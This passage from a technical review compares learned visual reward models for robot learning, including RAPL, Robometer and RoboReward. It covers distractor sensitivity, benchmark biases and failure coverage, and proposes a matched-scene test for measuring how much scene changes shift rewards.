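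Tuning can introduce a distractor if the encoder can't represent the person's real reason for a ranking. *Causal Confusion* reports a separate Feeding experiment in which the reward network did not receive the readings about the food, although the comparisons still depended on them. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The network instead put weight on an irrelevant joint angle and on parts of the robot's action, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Likewise, if RAPL's frozen layers don't represent whether a bag of chips is crushed, rankings based on crushing would push the encoder towards whatever else differed between the videos.

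On this evidence, tuning an encoder reduces the problem without escaping it.

### Comparisons without a human judge

Robometer's comparisons mostly come from rules. Liang and colleagues started from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters and trained it to make three kinds of predictions at once. For each frame of a successful video, it estimates progress, with the correct value rising evenly from the start to the end of the task. It also predicts whether the task is complete and, given two videos together, which one better carries out the instruction. At deployment, the model usually receives one video and its progress estimate is the reward, so the comparisons affect that reward only through the layers the three predictions share.

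Human evaluators had labeled about 12,000 of the roughly one million recordings with partial-completion scores, and the team watched 10 samples from each source to mark when the task actually ended.

The rules could introduce new distractors, and Liang and colleagues guarded against two. Longer videos might tend to be better or worse, so they cut every video to eight frames. A network might also recognise the collection a video came from instead of the task it shows, so when they paired videos of different tasks, they took both from the same collection half the time.

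To measure the value of the comparisons, Liang and colleagues trained three versions of the model. One set of models was trained only on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tested on LIBERO tasks held out of training. The other set was trained on the full collection and tested on real scenes recorded for the purpose. In the table, Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank failed, middling and successful attempts. The gap is the average difference in final score between successes and failures.

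| Training | LIBERO, tau | LIBERO, gap | Unseen real scenes, tau | Unseen real scenes, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons clearly helped in both settings, but the LIBERO results may overstate the benefit shown in the last row. Liang and colleagues made LIBERO failures by replaying successful attempts with random noise added to each action, and they report doing this for both training and test tasks. A model could have learned that shaky movement means failure, which would be a new distractor created by the training data. The real scenes are a better test, and adding failed attempts helped less there.

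On two of the held-out LIBERO tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies also learned faster with the full model than with either reduced version or with a reward given only for success.

### Results in unseen scenes

The real scenes came from three institutions and included robots and camera angles that were not in the training data. The paper gives two counts of the recordings, 976 and 571. Robometer reached a tau of 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the better of two RoboReward models. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so its larger dataset seems to have mattered more than its training recipe. Tau ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 across scenes.

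Robometer's progress estimates also had an average correlation of 0.94 with time in successful videos. This is weak evidence about distractors, since a model that output only the elapsed time would score 1. Tau is more informative because it compares attempts at the same task, but it doesn't measure how much a score would change if only the background changed.

An experiment with a Franka arm gives more direct evidence. The arm had to take a bowl from a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. During training, RoboReward falsely signaled success 45 times, often giving the maximum reward when the robot had handled the wrong object. Robometer produced no such errors.

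That record is hard to reconcile with the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts almost as highly as correct ones. The wrong-task pairs may explain this, because two recordings with different instructions usually differ in many ways, and a network can often pick the right one without learning to distinguish a drawer from its neighbour. The fifth video suggests that learning this distinction would require pairs from the same scene that differ only in which drawer opened.

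### Human judgement or failed attempts

Most of Robometer's improvement in the unseen scenes came before it was trained on any real failures or human scores for partial completion. Comparisons without failed attempts raised tau by 0.23, and adding the failures raised it by another 0.10. Those early comparisons used videos of the wrong task and videos that run partly backwards, which resemble a robot undoing its work. Liang and colleagues also tested the full model with one kind of pair removed from its training data at a time. Tau fell from 0.64 to 0.48 without the reversed videos, to 0.56 without the wrong-task pairs and to 0.59 without the pairs that contrast better and worse attempts. Examples of things going wrong, whether real or manufactured, evidently accounted for most of the gain.

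How much the comparisons improved the ordering of attempts also depended on how the network used them. Liang and colleagues trained a version that scores each video separately and compares the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, as direct reward prediction does. Its tau was 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for progress alone, although the gap between successes and failures still widened to 0.24.

Failures also need some kind of label, as Mattson and colleagues found with TCC. A rule or a sensor can often provide one for task success. No experiment has yet measured what human judgement adds by training the same model on the same pairs twice, once with labels from a rule and once with labels from people.

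In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) report that three leading robot reward models gave too much reward to unsafe contact, poor execution and shortcuts that human evaluators would penalise. All three authors had worked on RAPL's hardware study. They attribute the problem to a shortage of recorded bad behaviour, and found that even a modest amount of it brought the models closer to people's preferences. Some errors that seem to come from a lack of human judgement may therefore come from a lack of recorded failures. But their definition of bad behaviour includes some attempts that complete the task. A rule that pairs successes with failures can't mark these attempts as bad, so a person still has to.

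## Which benchmarks make the difference look larger or smaller

Tian and colleagues' preference-tuned encoder beat a time-trained encoder in one version of a simple pushing task but matched it in another. The two versions differed mainly in their definition of success. Benchmarks also differ in their graphics, how much the robot can practice, the kind of distractor, and whether they include failed attempts. Any of these differences can widen or narrow the gap between the same two encoders.

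### When only the outcome counts

X-MAGICAL is a two-dimensional simulator in which a robot, drawn as a plain shape, pushes other shapes into a goal region at the top of the screen. Tian and colleagues used it for three tasks. In the avoiding task, the user wants the robot and the object to stay out of an off-limits zone. In the grouping task, the user wants two objects to travel together. The third task drops the grouping preference, so only delivering the objects counts.

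In the avoiding task, the ground-truth reward at each moment is −d, where d is the object's distance from the goal region, minus 2 if the object is too close to the zone it must avoid. If a straight push takes the object through distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the first three positions are too close to the zone, the total reward is −6 − 6 = −12. A detour that stays clear of the zone, with distances of 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.7 and 0, earns a higher total of −8.2. Without the penalty, the straight push would score higher, with −6 against −8.2.

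RAPL learned from 150 rankings and succeeded about 80% of the time in the avoiding task and 60% in the grouping task, roughly matching a policy trained on the true reward. TCC, which learns by aligning videos in time, was trained on 500 demonstrations, and its policies did worse than RAPL's. In the example videos, TCC's reward rose whenever the robot got closer to the goal, even when the robot violated the user's preference. In the task where only progress toward the goal mattered, the two methods reached about the same final success rate, although RAPL's training was steadier.

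RAPL's lead therefore came from tasks where success depended on something that frame order doesn't capture. The reward formula may also have contributed. In X-MAGICAL, TCC's reward was the distance to a goal image, while RAPL's compared the whole attempt with expert videos. The tie between the two methods doesn't rule this out, because comparing whole attempts helps less when the route to the goal doesn't matter.

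A benchmark can also make the difference look smaller by counting an attempt as a success despite mistakes along the way. Luo and colleagues measured a 10.9-point rise in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer, but that figure excludes attempts in which the robot opened both the correct drawer and the wrong one. When they counted every attempt that opened the wrong drawer, the rise was 15.7 points.

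A success rate near zero also hides differences in how far policies got. This matters for RAPL's arm experiments, where every baseline's success rate stayed at about 10% or below. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded robot control policies by their progress through a task. On a block-ordering task, π0 completed 8% of 50 attempts and OpenVLA-OFT completed 0%, but π0 got three quarters of the way in 40% of attempts, compared with only 6% for OpenVLA-OFT. A learned progress model assigned these grades, so they include its errors. Still, baselines with similarly low success rates may have failed at quite different points.

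### Simple pictures and familiar robots

Direct reward prediction looks much better in X-MAGICAL, a 2D simulator, than with a simulated arm, where it succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. Tian and colleagues call it a competitive baseline in X-MAGICAL, though they also write that RAPL significantly outperformed all the baselines there.

The grouping task allows a fairly close comparison because the true reward, the number of rankings and the network design were the same in both simulators. The arm's task doesn't seem to have been harder to learn, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded about 70% of the time with the arm and 60% in X-MAGICAL. But along with realistic graphics, the arm simulator introduced a jointed robot that takes up part of the image and has to move in three dimensions. Any of these differences could have led the reward network to rely on something irrelevant.

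Another X-MAGICAL experiment, with graphics as simple as before, suggests that realism isn't the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues trained the rewards on videos of a short stick, then used them to train a gripper in the avoiding task and a longer stick in the grouping task. They report that the baselines stayed near zero, while RAPL did about as well as the true reward. In the grouping task, RAPL's success rate rose from about 60% to 80% with the longer stick, which is better at keeping objects together. Direct prediction had looked competitive only when the robot looked the same as in the ranked videos.

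X-MAGICAL with an unchanged robot is a poor test of distractor sensitivity because little in the image varies except the things that matter to the task.

### How much practice, how many trials

RAPL's policy reached 70% success in the avoiding task after 10 rounds of training, while the policy trained on the true reward needed 100 rounds to do the same. Comparing the two at round 10 would make the learned reward look far better than the true one, although the final success rates were similar.

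The amount of practice varies widely between experiments. In *RoboReward*'s hardware tests, a robot trained for at least 86 attempts (6,000 steps, with at most 70 per attempt). Luo and colleagues used 5,040 simulated attempts for each main training run. VIP's reward did about as well as a hand-written one on a simulated cabinet, but on a physical arm, most policies trained with it were worse after 100 attempts than at the start.

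A short training budget makes a reward look worse if robots learn from it slowly, but it can make an exploitable reward look better. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-object failures under Robometer increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved further from its starting point, so gentler training only slowed the increase. In one group of runs, training concentrated on whichever behaviour scored highest, and wrong-drawer openings replaced successes. The success rate fell in those runs, though a milder test of the same reward would have shown it rising.

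The number of test trials limits what hardware results can show. On a task that involved moving a toy monkey, *RoboReward* reports success rates of 75% with rewards from a person, 50% with its own 8-billion-parameter model and 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, each from 20 trials. At 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way, so the gap between the two models is probably real, while the gap between *RoboReward*'s model and the human rewards could be due to chance. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 trials of each policy. RAPL's hardware study used 15 arrangements per task, which is enough to reveal only large differences.

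Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, and some of its findings also hold on real robots. In 120 trials on a real arm, the drawer policies that Luo and colleagues had trained with Robometer failed by opening the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as the starting policy did. But the size of an effect may differ. Moving the camera changed the reward from Li and colleagues' method much more in simulation than on videos of real robots. A benchmark that used only simulation would therefore make distractors seem to matter much more than one that used only real videos.

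### Fixed, moving and mismatched distractors

A goal-distance reward can look more or less robust depending on whether a benchmark's distractors stay fixed, change during the attempt, or differ from those in the goal image. Fixed distractors that also appear in the goal image, as in VIP's simulated tests, affect the reward least, so a benchmark with only these can make almost any encoder look robust.

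Ji and colleagues tested visual noise, which behaves differently from all three. Their benchmark, RoboPulse, contains 1,800 pairs of moments from 1,622 recordings of robots and people. Given both moments, an evaluator has to decide whether the second shows more progress than the first or less. For the noise test, they replaced each image I with

Ĩ = (1 − α)I + αε

where ε is random noise drawn separately for every pixel and α is 0.05 or 0.10. The table shows the share of pairs judged correctly. The CLIP method compares images by their embeddings.

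| Evaluator | No noise | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| VLAC | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| CLIP, larger version | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| RoboReward | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

CLIP looks the most stable, but its accuracy started only 9 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. The test also provides little evidence about shadows, because random noise has no direction and can't imitate steady progress. Ji and colleagues also added the noise to every frame the evaluator used, including any reference images, which avoids a mismatch with the goal. Accuracy can also stay the same while the reward changes a lot, if both scores in a pair move together.

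In an appendix, Ji and colleagues argue that similarity to a single goal image is unreliable in principle because it will generally give equally good states different scores. For example, a robot can hold a cup securely with its wrist at several angles, and each looks different. A peg also becomes harder to see as it goes further into its hole, so the image may look less like progress even though the robot is making some.

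Ji and colleagues give convincing examples, but they claim more than their proof shows. They assume that the two states produce different images and that the similarity score isn't constant over all images. An encoder could meet both conditions and still give those two images the same embedding, and so the same score. The proof shows only that the formula doesn't guarantee equal scores. The size of any difference depends on the encoder, and they don't measure it. Zhang and colleagues also list viewpoint, object appearance and scene layout as weaknesses of visual goals, but they give no figures either.

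### A reward that only counts frames

A reward function could ignore the picture and return the fraction of the video that has played. In the made-up example below, one video shows a robot putting a cup in a rack. In the other, the robot lifts the cup, fumbles, and ends up almost where it began.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-counting reward, both videos | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
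| True progress, successful video | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True progress, failed video | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In the successful video, the reward and true progress rank the frames identically, so ρ is 1. The same would be true of any successful video in which progress never stalls or reverses, so a benchmark of only such videos would give this reward an average ρ of 1. In the failed video, the true ranks are 1, 3, 5, 4 and 2, so Σd² is 14 and ρ is 0.3. A benchmark split evenly between the two kinds of video would give an average of 0.65, which still looks fairly high. Yet both attempts finish with a reward of 1, so the final reward doesn't distinguish success from failure.

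A frame counter that rewarded elapsed seconds instead of the share of the video elapsed would do worse. A robot that fails often keeps trying until time runs out, so the longest failures would score above the quickest successes. A frame counter would score higher than VIP on the smoothness test because its reward never falls.

*RynnValue* (2026) reports that a model given several frames at once can learn to rely on their position in the sequence, which produces smooth curves that don't respond to failures or reversals. To discourage this, the model is trained on frames sampled at irregular intervals, with half of the sequences out of time order. VIP and R3M embed each image separately, so its position in the sequence isn't part of the input. Their embeddings can still track visible changes over time, such as a hand crossing the counter.

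Zhang and colleagues warn that some benchmarks can't catch this shortcut because they contain only successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* cites OpenGVL, a public leaderboard for progress estimation with six tasks, as one example. Liang and colleagues, who built Robometer and included failed attempts in its evaluation, point out that a reward model in use often has to score the failures a robot produces while exploring.

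### What RoboPulse and RoboRewardBench measure

RoboPulse contains many tasks but no failed attempts of the kind in the example. Ji and colleagues kept only phases of steady progress and removed pauses and back-and-forth movement, so a pair labelled as a step backwards is two frames of forward progress shown in reverse. Judging such a pair correctly requires putting two images in order, which is close to what time-trained encoders learn to do.

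The benchmark tests fine distinctions. It measures each step forward as a share of the remaining progress, so going from 0.8 to 0.9 counts as 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, while going from 0 to 0.1 counts as 0.1. Steps of up to a third make up 748 of the 1,800 pairs, and on these Robo-Dopamine was right 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54%. Ji and colleagues took this scale from Robo-Dopamine, which some of them also worked on, so the benchmark may favor that model.

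RoboRewardBench, the test set published with *RoboReward*, has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. A model watches a whole attempt, reads the instruction and gives a score from 1 to 5. The metric is the average difference between the model's score and the correct score, which people checked for every example. RoboArena, a collection in which robots succeeded and failed naturally, supplies 1,000 of the examples. The others come from successful demonstrations. *RoboReward* turned many of these into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure when the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf.

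Changing the instruction while keeping the same video can expose a reward function that only counts frames, because its reward rises as the video plays whether or not the video matches the instruction. This doesn't test sensitivity to distractors, because the scene stays the same.

The source of the failures affects what the benchmark appears to show. When the researchers trained their 4-billion-parameter model without manufactured failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 on the whole benchmark but barely changed on the RoboArena part, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that manufactured failures are needed for broad coverage, since RoboArena uses a single kind of robot. That is plausible, but the same process made the failures in the training and test sets, so the model may also have learned to recognise failures made that way.

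RoboReward performs very differently on the two benchmarks. Its 8-billion-parameter version ranks first of 22 models on RoboRewardBench, while the RoboReward model tested on RoboPulse was right on only 20% of pairs, well below chance. Ji and colleagues blame its five-point scale, which is too coarse for small steps. If two frames both get a 3 and a tie counts as an error, a model can easily score below 50%. This weakness might hardly matter when choosing between finished attempts.

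Neither RoboPulse nor RoboRewardBench scores R3M, VIP or LIV. RoboPulse covers newer progress models, general vision-language models and CLIP, and every model on RoboRewardBench answers a written prompt, which R3M, VIP and LIV can't do. Zhang and colleagues' survey reports no scores of its own. The current benchmarks therefore provide almost no evidence on the dispute about time-trained and preference-tuned encoders.

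### Which failures

Including failures isn't enough if most of them are easy to recognise. Luo and colleagues measured how often Robometer scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On the drawer task the figure was 0.850, where 0.5 is guessing. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average,

A = λ·A_wrong + (1 − λ)·A_other

where λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. Here λ was about 0.17, so A_other works out at about 0.91. If half the failures had been wrong-drawer openings, the same reward would have scored about 0.73. With nothing but wrong-drawer failures, it would have scored 0.54.

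Luo and colleagues' results complicate *RoboReward*'s finding that more accurate rewards train better policies. In three simulated tasks, *RoboReward* found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward's accuracy on held-out attempts and the success of the resulting policy. The rewards were versions of one model at different stages of training, including the untrained original, so their accuracy probably varied widely. Luo and colleagues measured how well Robometer separated successes from wrong-drawer failures before training. Across their drawer settings, this had a correlation of only 0.10 with the later change in wrong-drawer openings. Comparing the average score of those failures with the average over all attempts predicted the change much better, with a correlation of 0.80.

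Liang and colleagues deliberately chose the comparisons in their survey's benchmark to cover several kinds of failure. Some attempts show motion without its intended effect, some break a condition, such as using the wrong destination, and some achieve something and then lose it. Another set shows the same attempt from a camera that captures the decisive moment and from one that doesn't. This is close to a distractor test because the attempt stays fixed while the picture changes, but it tests whether an evaluator detects when the view doesn't show enough.

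### A matched-scene test

A test of distractor sensitivity would replay an attempt with exactly the same movements and change only the scene. This is straightforward in a simulator, which can save every position and render the images again under different lighting. Luo and colleagues already re-render attempts this way, but the only change they make is to move the irrelevant objects back.

Distractors are harder to add to real images than to simulated ones. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) describes using an image generator to add distracting objects to the opening images of 10 robot tasks, with instructions not to move anything already there. Testing a reward function this way would require consistent edits in every frame it scored, and someone would have to check that the original objects hadn't moved.

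The change in reward then needs a scale. Dividing it by the gap between a successful and a failed attempt gives

sensitivity = average change in reward when the scene changes / (reward for success − reward for failure)

where the average ignores the sign of each change and the lower line uses the original scene. The numbers below are invented. They show the total reward for one successful and one failed attempt.

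| | Time-trained encoder | Preference-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original scene | 10.0 | 0.90 |
| Failure, original scene | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| Success, changed scene | 7.6 | 0.81 |
| Failure, changed scene | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| Average change | 2.1 | 0.075 |
| Gap between success and failure | 6.0 | 0.30 |
| Sensitivity | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The raw change in reward is 28 times as large for the time-trained encoder, mostly because its rewards are on a larger scale. As a percentage of the successful attempt's reward, the changes are 24% and 10%. The two encoders are much closer when the change is measured against the gap in reward between success and failure. A sensitivity of 1 would mean that changing the scene moved the reward by as much as that gap.

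Each attempt would need several altered versions. One would change the lighting in both the attempt and the goal image, another would change it only in the attempt, and a third would have a shadow drift while the robot worked. The third would also need a step-by-step comparison of rewards, because total reward can hide the effect of a shadow that comes and goes.

A fair comparison should vary only the encoders' training signal and keep the network, videos and reward formulas the same. The failed attempts in the test should include near misses and wrong objects, because easy failures would widen the reward gap between success and failure and make every encoder look less sensitive to distractors.

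The training would also have to run twice, once with constant lighting across the videos and once with lighting that varies independently of the rankings. If training on rankings makes an encoder discount lighting, the preference-tuned encoder should be less sensitive in the second run than in the first. The time-trained encoder's sensitivity should fall less, unless the lighting changes also disrupt the order of the frames.

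The test doesn't require a robot to practise, and because each attempt serves as its own control, it should need far fewer attempts than a comparison of success rates. Changing the scene wouldn't affect the frame counter's reward, but that reward also wouldn't differ between success and failure, so the frame counter would get no score instead of a perfect one.
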